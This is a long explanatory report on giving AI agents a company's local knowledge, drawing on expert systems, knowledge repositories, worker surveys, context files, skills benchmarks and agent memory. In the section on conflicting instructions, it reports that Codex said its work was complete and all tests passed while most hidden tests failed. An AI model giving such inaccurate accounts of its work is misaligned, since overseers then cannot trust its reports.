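*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 about half of XCON's rules changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new programming language designed for easier maintenance.

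Much of this work would have been necessary even if the first interviews had been perfect, because Digital kept introducing new products. Knowledge in some fields changes less. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, note that the builders of Dendral, which worked out chemical structures from laboratory data, could program the knowledge for interpreting those data directly into procedures because that knowledge was fairly static. A company's local knowledge usually keeps changing, as Digital's product list did.

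In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, Polit calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's own staff needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over XCON. The company later trained maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. But Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year.

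### Social and everyday knowledge

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing laboratories that built expert systems. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) she argued that knowledge engineers treated knowledge as something inside one expert's head that they could extract by interview, and so left out social and everyday knowledge. The factory's practice with incomplete orders is a good example of such knowledge. Someone who asks an expert how to configure a computer learns about cables and cabinets, but not what the people on the factory floor do with the diagram.

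Expert systems lacked everyday knowledge partly because nobody thinks to mention it. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked the example of a medical program that, given a description of a rusty old car, might diagnose measles. Failure of this kind, just outside a system's field, is known as brittleness. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand as statements in formal logic. He hoped it would eventually have enough common sense to learn the rest by reading. In a 1987 paper, he and Feigenbaum argued that general problem-solving methods are not enough, because a program needs knowledge to narrow down the possibilities it considers. Cyc's staff wrote millions of statements over the following decades, but language models acquired a broad, if uneven, command of everyday knowledge without anyone writing it out as logic.

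### How far the precedent applies to language models

A company that writes instructions for an AI agent avoids several of the difficulties of building expert systems. An agent can read Priya's notes as she wrote them, so nobody has to translate them into code. It can usually handle a vague phrase or a missing step. Its general knowledge also makes it much less brittle than MYCIN.

General knowledge also supplies the reasons behind general rules. A current model's training data explains why doctors avoid tetracycline in young children, so the model can recognize when that reason might not apply. It cannot do this for a purely local rule unless someone writes down the reason along with the rule. For example, Harrow could state that the four extra days are for inspection.

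When MYCIN lacked a fact, it prompted the user for it or skipped the rule. An agent can carry on without the fact, but it may do so by following the usual practice elsewhere, and the reader gets no sign that anything was missing.

Companies still have to draw out experts' knowledge and keep it current. Experts leave out just as much when they write for a language model as they did when they talked to a knowledge engineer. McDermott's method of showing experts mistakes should still work, and it is faster now, since an agent can draft 20 customer emails in a few minutes for Priya to correct. Changing a sentence in a file also takes far less training than changing a rule in XCON, but someone still has to notice that the practice has changed, and at some companies finding that person may be harder than making the edit.

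### Interviews conducted by language models

A language model could also do the interviewing. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, tested this in 864 simulations of fictional companies with 20, 75 or 200 employees. In each simulation, an interviewing agent had to describe a database table, including what its columns meant and how they related to one another. One employee started out knowing everything about the table, and facts spread from that person to others like an infection, with a chance of transmission that fell over time.

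The agent had the organization chart but did not know the informal connections between colleagues. It began by asking someone junior a question. It then updated its description, scored the result out of ten, listed what was missing, and decided whether to continue with the same employee or move on. If someone mentioned a colleague who might know more, the agent went to that colleague next.

In 820 of the simulations (94.9%), the final description mentioned every column. The agent often managed without the employee who knew everything, reaching that person in 48% of simulations of the smallest companies and 14% of simulations of the largest. Informal connections reduced the average number of contacts the agent made from about 36, when employees had no connections outside the hierarchy, to about 15, when they had the most.

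Mentioning every column was easy, however, because the agent had the column names from the start. A language model that graded the descriptions gave them 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.7 for coherence. The agent rated its own descriptions 7.4 out of 10 on average, but the average fell to 6.7 when the same scoring prompt included the correct description, so the agent had somewhat overrated its work.

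The larger problem is that a language model, GPT-4o mini, played the employees as well as the agent. The researchers had written each employee's share of the facts into its instructions, so everything an employee knew was already in words and none of it was tacit. The simulated employees had not practised a skill until its steps blended together, and they had no reason to withhold anything. The simulations therefore tested a useful ability, finding out who knows something and combining partial answers, but they cannot show whether an agent can get a skilled person to describe a decision that the person does not notice making.

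Zuin and colleagues have begun trying the system with real employees at their employer, Kunumi. They report better documentation, but the results are preliminary and they give no figures. A more informative trial would have a language model and a trained human interviewer question the same experts, then compare how many mistakes an agent makes with each set of notes. Records of actual work may be a better source than interviews, as they were in the study of maths tutors. For Priya, that would mean starting from her emails and asking her only about the ones the agent would have written differently.

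## Why did company knowledge repositories go unused, and will workers fill them for agents?

In the 1990s many large companies tried to collect knowledge from all their staff at once, rather than from one expert at a time as an interviewer does. They set up shared databases, or knowledge repositories, and asked staff to file project reports, old proposals and descriptions of good practice for colleagues elsewhere to reuse. Managers called this knowledge management. Many of the databases stayed nearly empty or filled with documents that hardly anyone opened.

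A repository can fail because people don't contribute to it, don't search it, can't apply what they find, or don't keep it current. AI agents should largely solve the search problem, since an agent has no deadline of its own and will look through whatever its permissions allow. Whether agents help with the other problems depends on what caused them.

### A consulting firm that bought Lotus Notes

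In *Learning from Notes*, Orlikowski (1992) studied one office of Alpha, a pseudonym for a large consulting firm, over five months in 1991. Alpha had bought Lotus Notes, an early program for email and shared databases, so that its consultants around the world could share their expertise. In more than 90 interviews, Orlikowski found that people had adopted email but were not using the databases to share what they knew.

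One reason was that Alpha judged its consultants on billable hours, the time it could charge to clients, and they did not think time spent on Notes was billable. "What would I charge it to?" one asked. This discouraged them from both writing entries and reading them.

Consultants also competed with one another. Only a few could become principals, the firm's highest rank, and those who weren't promoted were expected to leave. Being the only expert on something gave a consultant an advantage. One said of putting information into a database, "There will be nothing that's privy to you, so you will lose power."

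Others worried about how colleagues would use their work. On the phone, they could explain what a piece of advice did not cover, but they could not do that for someone reading a database entry. One consultant feared that somebody would find a memo and miss the later one that cancelled it. Team Agent made much the same mistake with old files.

Alpha's technical staff did not bill hours or compete for promotion, and they did use Notes to share solutions to technical problems. That comparison suggests the incentives mattered. But the technical staff also understood the software, while some consultants did not know what it was for, and one asked if it was a new version of a spreadsheet program. Orlikowski saw only the first months of use at one office, and habits there may have changed later.

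### When people shared and it still didn't work

Better incentives would not have solved everything. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) surveyed 122 attempts at eight companies to copy a successful practice from one part of the company to another. Questionnaires went to the unit that had the practice, the unit that wanted it and a third party. Szulanski estimated how strongly each of nine obstacles was related to the difficulties people reported. The table shows five of the nine, with weights that can be read roughly like regression coefficients.

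| Obstacle | Weight |
|---|---|
| The receiving unit lacked the background to understand and use the practice | 0.53 |
| People did not fully understand why the practice worked | 0.34 |
| The two units had a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
| The receiving unit lacked motivation | 0.18 |
| The unit that had the practice lacked motivation | 0.05 |

Szulanski concluded that managers blame motivation too much. However, the companies chose which transfers to submit, and few of these had run into serious trouble or been abandoned. A unit that refuses to share anything produces no transfer to study. The results therefore apply mainly to units that had already agreed to cooperate, and they are compatible with what Orlikowski saw at Alpha. The main analysis also used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, and only the three largest weights were stable.

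A note that serves one reader may be useless to another, because readers need different amounts of background. Markus (2001), in *Toward a Theory of Knowledge Reuse*, distinguishes people who reuse their own team's records, people who do similar work elsewhere, novices looking for expertise, and analysts who search old records for a new purpose. At Harrow Pumps, Priya's note "usual terms for Calder" is enough for her own use. A novice would need her to spell out the terms, but she gains nothing by doing so.

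Documents can also do harm even when people understand them. Haas and Hansen (2005), in *When using knowledge can hurt performance*, studied 182 proposals for client work by sales teams at a management consulting company. Highly experienced teams were more likely than inexperienced ones to lose a bid if they used documents from the firm's databases. Teams that especially needed to stand out from competitors also won less often when they used these documents. In other situations, the firm's knowledge helped.

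An experienced team presumably had less to learn from old documents, and borrowing from them may have made its proposal less original. But nobody assigned the documents at random, and teams with difficult bids may have been more likely to look for them.

### Why Eureka worked

Xerox had more success with its repair technicians, who told each other about strange faults over meals. In the 1990s it built a database called Eureka for the same kind of knowledge, starting with technicians in France. A technician who had solved a problem the manual didn't cover could write a short tip giving the symptom, cause and repair. Experienced technicians checked the tip before Xerox released it to everyone, with the author's name attached. The rule about running a copier with error E053 until F066 appears would have fitted easily into such a tip.

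Several things made this easier than sharing expertise at Alpha. The readers did the same job as the writers, so a tip could leave out what technicians already knew. A fault on a given model is much the same in Lyon as in Chicago, while consultants' clients differ more. A technician can also soon tell whether a repair has worked, but a consultant may never find out why a proposal failed. Technicians had less to lose by sharing, because a colleague who could fix the same fault was hardly a rival, and a good tip improved its author's reputation. Xerox introduced all these features together, so the case can't show which mattered most.

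### What changes when the reader is an agent

Agents do search for documents, although those in the WorkWorlds experiment still missed some they needed. Agents should also have less trouble with Szulanski's largest obstacle, a receiving unit's lack of background knowledge, because general training gives them much of that background. But if the people who developed a practice don't know why it works, an agent reading their description can't tell which details it has to copy exactly. The scientists who failed to build lasers from written sources alone had the same problem.

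In Markus's terms, an agent is mostly a novice. It may know more about pump contracts than Priya does and still not know what "usual terms" means. Harrow would get more from its agent if Priya wrote as she would for a new colleague, but that would be extra work for her.

Agents could worsen the problem that Haas and Hansen found. Finding and adapting an old proposal used to take a team hours, and an agent can do it in minutes, so more of a firm's bids may start from the same few documents. This prediction could be wrong if managers ask agents for something original.

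Agents can help keep records current. For example, an agent could compare a price list with recent invoices and list the entries that no longer match. But someone who knows the business still has to decide which version is right, and every new record adds to that person's work.

Contributing may also take less effort. An agent can draft a summary from existing emails and project files, which leaves the expert only to correct it, and some companies now record staff at work. But while a consultant at Alpha worried about giving a rival colleague an advantage, a worker who fills a repository for agents may worry about being replaced entirely.

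### Would workers let an agent use what they know?

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested this with 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management. Each worked through a simulated problem from their own field, such as a customer who wanted a larger discount than the salesperson could approve. They explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model turned their explanations and answers into a draft agent skill (a reusable package of instructions for one kind of task), which the participants corrected. They then decided whether to release their material to an organization's repository. The researchers told a random half that other professionals would use it, and the rest that AI systems would.

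Thirty of the 31 people in the first group agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of the 30 in the second (76.7%). The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on just one refusal in the first group and seven in the second. Five people in the AI group raised the risk of being replaced, compared with one in the other group.

Participants also rated how different conditions would affect their willingness to contribute, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no change. Credit for later use scored 6.07 in the AI group and 4.97 in the human group. The ability to correct, restrict or withdraw a contribution scored 6.03 and 5.26. Some participants wanted to stay anonymous, so credit need not involve naming contributors publicly.

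Song and colleagues note that people in a paid study may agree to share their thoughts more readily than they would at work. The participants were also sharing only an hour's thoughts about an invented case, and a salesperson might do that but still not share what they know about a real customer. Still, most people in the AI group agreed, so a company that asks for contributions should expect to get some.

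Fear of replacement is common outside this experiment. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) cites a Software Finder survey of 1,005 US workers, in which 45% gave this fear as their reason for holding back. But that survey was about using AI tools, and people may feel differently about teaching them.

A larger experiment tested whether people share less once they know what the records are for. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) recruited 1,039 US workers online. More than 80% said they had knowledge, such as how to deal with clients, that their employer had not recorded and would lose if they left. Each person watched one of two short videos about office tasks that AI can do. Only one of the videos explained that companies can train AI on records of employees' work.

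People who saw that version were less willing to share. Their score on an index of unwillingness, covering actions such as documenting their work in detail and handing over their personal AI prompts, was 35% higher than the other group's. Only one of the five kinds of sharing in the index showed a statistically significant difference by itself. The survey also recorded only what people said they would do, and they risked nothing by saying they would refuse their employer.

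A later version of the study offered 971 people a $10 bonus to sell their past survey answers for AI training, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. Because the decision involved money, this is better evidence that awareness changes behaviour. But survey answers are not local knowledge, and an online survey-taker has no manager or teammates to disappoint by refusing.

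### A model of withholding

Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model to work out when withholding makes sense. It has one company, several workers and two periods. In the first period, the workers' contributions leave records that can train an AI system. In the second, the company can use that system to fill a worker's position, so it has less to lose if it and the worker fail to agree on a wage.

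Suppose, for example, that three equally skilled account managers each produce work worth 100 a year, and each is paid half of what the company would lose without them. Without AI, each earns 50. If the company trains an AI on the first year's records, and the AI can do 60 worth of work in an empty position in the second year, losing a worker then costs the company only 40, and each manager's wage falls to 20.

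Workers who expect this have a reason to hold back in the first year. If they do, the company gets less work out of them that year and a worse AI the next. In the extreme case where workers face no penalty for holding back, they contribute nothing in the first year, and both they and the company end up worse off than if the AI had never existed. A company could therefore gain by promising not to train AI on its workers' records, provided they believed the promise.

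One proposed remedy is to let each worker decide whether to sell their own records. Workers then have no reason to withhold what they know, because a worwho fails to reach a deal can withdraw those records. But the other workers' records remain. If all three account managers know the same things, the AI works just as well without any one manager's records, so each manager's bargaining position is as weak as before.

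Under collective ownership, the workers bargain as a group over pay and records. If the talks fail, the company has no workers and no data to run the AI on, so one worker's contribution can't weaken another's position. The table applies the model's formulas to the three account managers, assuming any one person's records are enough to train the AI.

| Who controls the records | Second-year pay if the AI can produce 60 | Second-year pay if it can produce 120 |
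|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no AI | 50 | 50 |
| The company, if workers hold nothing back | 20 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 20 | 0 |
| The workers together | 50 | 60 |

Workers prefer individual ownership. Among people who had seen the video about training, support for it was about 70% according to Cullen and colleagues' text and 64% according to their chart. Collective ownership and a ban on using work data for AI each had about 46% support.

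The case against individual ownership depends on how much workers' knowledge overlaps. It is strong for Harrow's four-day rule, which anyone on the sales desk could supply. But only Priya knows how to handle the buyer at Calder Foods, so the right to withdraw her records would protect her much better than it would protect someone who had recorded the four-day rule. A good deal of local knowledge is, like Priya's, held by only one person.

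The model also assumes that sharing knowledge takes no effort and withholding it does. That is reasonable for recorded calls, where employees have to go out of their way to hide anything, but less realistic for a written guide, which takes hours of work, as the consultants at Alpha knew. If a group shared the proceeds equally, each member would be tempted to leave the writing to others. Groups may also quarrel over how to divide the money, particularly when some members know much more than others, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves this out.

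### Can a worker take the knowledge back?

Any kind of ownership requires a way to find a worker's contribution and remove it. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this gets harder over time. In its example, a customer support worker replaces an AI system's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The software logs the correction, a quality team turns it into a model answer that the AI can look up, and developers may later use the original and corrected replies to train the next version of the assistant.

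The company can delete a correction stored as a separate document if it has kept track of the copies. Once a model has been trained on the correction, however, developers would have to retrain the model without it or try to make the model unlearn it. Current unlearning methods are hard to verify and can damage the model's other abilities.

Ekelhart and colleagues therefore want companies to record who contributed each item, and how confidential it is, when it is written. They also propose storing workers' general methods separately from client information and following a set procedure when someone leaves. This would work for a template or a checklist, but it would be harder for Priya's notes on the Calder buyer, which mix her own judgement with Harrow's confidential information in the same sentences. Ekelhart and colleagues accept that workers and employers produce such knowledge jointly,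 and they leave open the legal question of who should own it.

### A trial of credit for AI coworkers

A company could also reward people for contributing. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), in *Creating AI Coworkers*, registered a trial of this at a large consulting firm, the kind of business where Orlikowski found that sharing went unrewarded. The firm is inviting about 5,000 employees, in roughly 300 teams, to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge. Only half the teams, chosen at random, are offered rewards for the agents they create: recognition, better promotion prospects, and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave.

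The trial also varies whether employees expect to compete. Some learn that the firm may combine similar agents, in which case their creators would share any credit based on what each contributed. Others learn that the firm won't combine agents, so their agent would compete with their colleagues' agents.

The trial began in July 2026 and is due to end in July 2027. Its registry entry lists no results so far. The researchers expect only 10 to 20% of the employees to answer the invitation, and those who do may be keener on AI than the rest. The main outcome is whether people sign up, but the researchers also plan to measure how much time and data employees put into training their agents, which should help to distinguish real contributions from token ones. Neither sign-ups nor the time and data contributed would show whether a consultant had left out their most valuable knowledge.

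## Do written instructions and skill files bring agents up to speed?

Once someone has put local knowledge into words, the simplest way to give it to an agent is in a text file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source software projects that already have such a file, called a context file. Most of the evidence therefore comes from programming, where researchers can also check an agent's work automatically.

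### How the text reaches the model

A developer saves the context file under an agreed name, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the main folder of the repository that holds a project's code and documentation. When a session starts, the agent's software copies the whole file into the context window, so the model's input includes every line, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

An agent skill is a folder with a main file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts, templates or examples. At first the agent gets only the skill's name and a one-line description. If the description seems to fit the task, the agent opens the main file, and then any others it needs. A company can therefore keep many skills without filling the context window, but an agent may never open a skill whose description is vague.

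Suppose the programmers at Harrow Pumps maintain the software that stores customers' orders, and their context file includes these two lines:

> The "orders" folder contains the code for orders, and the "tests" folder contains the tests.
>
> Never rename a column in the orders table. The factory's planning spreadsheet finds columns by name.

The first line is useless because an agent can quickly list the folders itself. The second is valuable because the code contains no reference to the spreadsheet, which is on a computer in the factory. Without it, an agent could rename a column, pass every test and still stop the factory's planning the next morning.

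Real instruction files mix rules and descriptions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) classified the statements in these files and found that, in the average project, 53% were rules, 30% descriptions and the rest references such as commands. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, counted about 24 instructions per file.

### Do context files help agents finish coding tasks?

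In a study first published in February 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent did every task once without a context file, once with a file it had generated, and once with the developers' file.

| Agent | No file | Machine-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
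| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in five. Machine-written files did not help on these tasks or on another 300 from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real problems from popular Python projects. The machine-written files raised the cost of running the agents by 20 to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

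The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a package-management tool, 1.6 times per task when the file named it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. Eight of the 12 developers' files contained overviews of the project, but these did not help agents reach the files they had to change any sooner.

The machine-written files were probably of so little use because they mostly repeated what the agent could read elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documentation, these files raised success by 2.7 points on average.

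### What the design left out

The experiment also gave context files little chance to supply local knowledge. Many of the original requests were vague, and some were empty, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each one as a complete description, using the developers' discussion and their finished solution. If a new feature displayed a message, the description had to give the message's exact wording. Rewriting SWE-bench tasks in the same way raised GPT-5.2's success rate without a context file from 57.0% to 70.8%. The rewritten descriptions had already clarified what the vague requests meant, which is a large part of what an experienced colleague contributes.

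The tests then checked only whether the software worked, so an agent could ignore the team's habits about naming or documentation and still pass. These choices were reasonable for a fair test of programming, but they make the result weak evidence about whether a context file helps an agent work the way the team wants.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) measures whether agents follow a project's norms separately from whether their code works. The guide for Jinja, one of the projects studied, requires a change log entry with every code change. One agent added a feature to Jinja, wrote tests and updated the documentation inside the code. Its work passed all 171 functional checks, but it did not add the change log entry.

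The researchers built a program, RepoNorm, that extracts such rules from a project's guides, settings and code, and arranges them by the folders they apply to. They gave three models 121 tasks with no extra guidance, with general documentation generated by another program, or with RepoNorm's rules. The table shows how often the agents met requirements about tests, documentation, change logs and style.

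| Model | No guidance | General documentation | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% | 34.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% | 29.3% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The rules clearly helped, but general documentation didn't. The share of solutions that worked also rose by 6 to 9 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. Agents still broke more than half of these requirements with the rules available. The best of the three models produced fully working code that followed every applicable rule in only 10 of the 121 tasks, up from 4.

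Jinja's change-log rule was already in a guide that the agent could have opened, so repeating a written rule can be worthwhile if the agent wouldn't otherwise look for it. However, all three models were small and cheap, and a stronger model might have read the guide unprompted. Other rules appear only on project websites, where an agent working on the code would never load them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found examples of this when it examined the written AI policies of 102 open-source communities.

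### Two follow-ups

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, using the developers' own descriptions of each change. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex solved 59% without and 57% with. Khatri examined the near misses and found programming errors that no fact in a context file would have prevented. But the tests again checked only whether the code worked, and the study was so small that it would have detected even a 30-point improvement little more than half the time.

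One line in the file for a project called opshin, a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, did change how an agent worked. Claude Code started the full set 3.7 times per run on average without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the runs with the file took about a quarter less time. This is weak evidence because Khatri noticed it only afterwards, in five tasks, but it is plausible because an agent has no quick way to find out how long the tests take.

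*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, October 2026) tested whether models could rebuild software from a context file alone. Two models wrote files for five very small Python libraries, covering every combination of five topics: an overview, the main functions, implementation details, testing, and steps for rebuilding the library. The same models then tried to rebuild each library from the file. Gemma 4 never passed all the original tests, and GPT-5.4 did so 13% of the time. Covering more topics did not reliably help, and the best results came from files that covered one to three topics.

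Polandra and colleagues tried each combination only once per library and model, so small differences between topics mean little. Their agents also could not read the existing code, unlike the agent in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment. Polandra and colleagues' results therefore don't show that, for example, rebuilding steps belong in an ordinary context file.

### Skills that add a method

Results for skills look much better. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and agent software on 87 tasks in eight fields. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had chosen for that task. The skills had to explain how to handle a type of problem and could not contain the answer to the particular task.

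Average success rose 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 12.6 in office work, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where a model's training least covered the necessary procedures.

In one task, agents had to use river data to find monitoring stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised and succeeded 1.9% of the time. A skill that named the statistical method the US Geological Survey uses and showed how to run it raised their success rate to 68.5%.

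A company should expect less than the 16.6-point gain from an average skill. Contributors had to submit tasks that skills made much easier, and reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. The skills also came from the top quarter for quality. They averaged 10.1 on the researchers' 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills.

Skills that models wrote for themselves did not help. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier version of SkillsBench in which they lowered success by 1.3 points. In the current version, three agents did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse with self-written skills than with none. Part of that loss comes from the experiment's design, because some agents used up their session writing the skill and never finished the task, and others never opened the skills. But some self-written skills were also wrong or incomplete. One,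 for measuring vital signs by radar, lacked a cross-check that the human-chosen skill included, and its limits were too loose to catch an implausible result.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The flood skill gave agents a method they rarely found on their own, whereas the machine-written context files mostly repeated the project's documentation. The same explanation fits the self-written skills, because a model that has not tried the task can write down only what it already knows or can see. Skills that a model improves through repeated trials are different because each trial can reveal something new.

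The format matters much less. Someone could put the flood method in a context file, or write a skill that only lists a project's folders. The effect sizes aren't comparable, because SkillsBench selected tasks on which skills help, while Gloaguen and colleagues took ordinary requests and filled in missing details.

Neither experiment directly tested private local knowledge. The Geological Survey's method is public, and any hydrologist could have supplied it. The closest case is Bakal's description of 87 skills that cover Yahoo's own procedures. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them 2.6 hours a week on average. The estimate is encouraging, but METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

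### Instructions that agents ignore

Written instructions are useful only if agents follow them. Voria and colleagues linked 621 context files to 6,541 changes agents had made in real projects, and wrote scripts to check whether each change followed the relevant instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but the rate ranged from always to never depending on the instruction.

The real pattern is probably less extreme, because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change for the scripts to check and so could score only 0% or 100%. Many instructions, such as running a style checker before finishing, also leave no trace in the finished code. If a rule must hold every time, it is safer to have software check it or to use permissions to block actions that would break it.

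### Long, conflicting and outdated instructions

The evidence on length is mixed. In SkillsBench, short and medium-length skills were associated with gains of 19 to 21.5 points, while the longest were associated with a gain of only 0.7. But only five tasks had skills that long, and those tasks may have been harder to help with. Gloaguen and colleagues found no relation between a context file's length and success.

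More instructions create more opportunities to mislead. Skills lowered average success on 13 of SkillsBench's 87 tasks, though by no more than 7.4 points. In the cases the researchers examined, a skill typically led the agent away from a simpler method that would have worked, or towards a tool it couldn't debug. They recommend that every skill include the limits of where it applies and a simpler fallback.

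Two sensible rules can also conflict. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a 278-word file that included one rule to do exactly what the task specified and another to use idempotency keys. These labels let a system recognize a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The tasks did not specify the keys. Three agents left them out, and their scores barely changed. The fourth, Codex, treated them as a requirement, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests had passed, but more than half of the hidden tests failed.

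Dhuri had not noticed the conflict when writing the file, and nothing in it indicated which rule took priority. The hidden tests put the task first, but a payments company might well want the keys every time. The 11 steps came from only four small projects, and each agent did each task once, so Codex might not make the same choice again.

Context files also go out of date, as Harrow's would if the inspection time changed and nobody edited the four-day rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an automatic checker whose heading no longer gave the correct number of rules, and advises teams to maintain context files as carefully as software settings.

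### What to write down

The evidence supports giving the agent a short file of facts and rules it would otherwise miss, and putting specialized methods in separate skills. The table gives examples for Harrow's office agent.

| What to include | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A convention that the agent can't find in its files | Add four working days for inspection before quoting a date | No direct test, but agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment used tools that the file named |
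| A duty that is easy to overlook | Record every changed date in the order log | He and colleagues' results on project rules |
| A hidden cost or delay | The full stock report takes 40 minutes, so request one product at a time | Khatri's observation about the slow tests |
| A specialized method, as a skill | How to prepare export papers for a pump, with a completed example | Li and colleagues' results on skills |

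It is probably also worth including a line on where to find information kept in an unlikely place, since agents in the WorkWorlds experiment often failed to find the right document. At Harrow, that line could direct agents to the email archive, not the customer database, for promises made to customers. The file can omit folder descriptions and general advice such as "write clearly". Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out whatever a project's main documentation already covers, but a rule that agents keep missing there is worth repeating.

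Each rule also needs a scope, so the line about inspection should state whether it covers spare parts. Harrow can find such gaps by giving the agent some old requests and asking the sales desk to check the dates.

Some of what the agent needs to know changes too quickly for a standing file. Priya's promise to phone the buyer at Calder Foods before sending bad news concerns one order, and it will be out of date within a month or two. Nobody at Harrow will edit the context file every time an account manager makes a promise by phone.

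## Can an agent's stored experience replace years on the job?

Agent memory can hold facts that change too quickly for a context file. If Priya mentions her promise to the buyer at Calder Foods while an agent helps her with an email, software can save the promise and supply it the next time someone asks the agent to write to Calder. Over several years, these records might add up to something like the experience of a long-serving employee.

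Priya's own experience includes more than facts. She has sent hundreds of delay notices and seen from the replies which ones caused trouble. She remembers exceptions, such as the customer whose invoices go to a different address every December. People in the factory like her enough to warn her when a date is about to slip. She also has a sense of what is normal, so she ignores a three-day delay but starts making calls when the same order slips twice in a week.

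Exceptions should be easiest for an agent to store. It might also learn what is normal, since it can count past delays in the order system more accurately than Priya remembers them. But the warnings from the factory depend on other people's goodwill, which an agent can't get from a database. Whether it can learn from customers' replies depends on how its memory works.

### How a memory system turns a task into a lesson

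Suppose an order for Calder is running late. Harrow's agent offers to ship the finished pumps now and the rest in two weeks, and the buyer gladly accepts. Another customer, the invented utility Marl Water, would hate the same offer because it has to hire a crane for every delivery.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system simple enough to show where this episode could go wrong. The software first records the task, including the request and the agent's actions. The record contains only what passed through the agent, which Sundaresan calls "residues" of tacit knowledge. If Calder's buyer had told Priya by phone that two production lines were idle, the record would show that the offer worked but not why.

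Next, a language model reads the record and judges whether the task succeeded. Its judgements were right 72.7% of the time on a set of online shopping tasks with known outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different accuracy, and the agent did about equally well with any between 70% and 90%. At Harrow, the model would read the buyer's friendly reply and record a success. A complaint the following month about paying for two deliveries would come too late to change that judgement.

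The model then extracts up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. In a version of the system that compares several attempts at the same task, the instructions tell the model not to mention specific websites or queries, so that the lessons apply widely. This is sensible for web browsing, but it would turn the Calder episode into "When an order is late, offer to ship the finished items first". That lesson leaves out the customer, and the advice was right only because of who the customer was.

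The software stores the new lessons with the old ones. The researchers kept ReasoningBank simple by never removing lessons, so contradictory ones can build up. Harrow would also have to decide which teams' agents could read each lesson, since Team Agent's users described worries about leaks.

When a new request arrives, the software retrieves the lessons from the past task whose wording is closest in meaning. "Tell Marl Water that its pumps will be late" closely resembles the Calder request, so the agent gets the advice about partial shipments. Retrieving more lessons doesn't reduce this risk. The agent succeeded on 39.0% of the shopping tasks with no memory, 49.7% with lessons from one past task and 44.4% with lessons from four, perhaps because some of the lessons conflicted.

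The last step, which ReasoningBank lacks, is to revise or delete lessons that turn out to be wrong. Marl's buyer would probably complain by phone to an account manager, who may not know that the agent has a stored lesson about partial shipments. Deleting the lesson would be a mistake, since it is right for Calder. The lesson needs a condition, such as first checking whether the customer accepts separate deliveries, and somebody has to compare the two cases to find that condition.

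### How much memory helps

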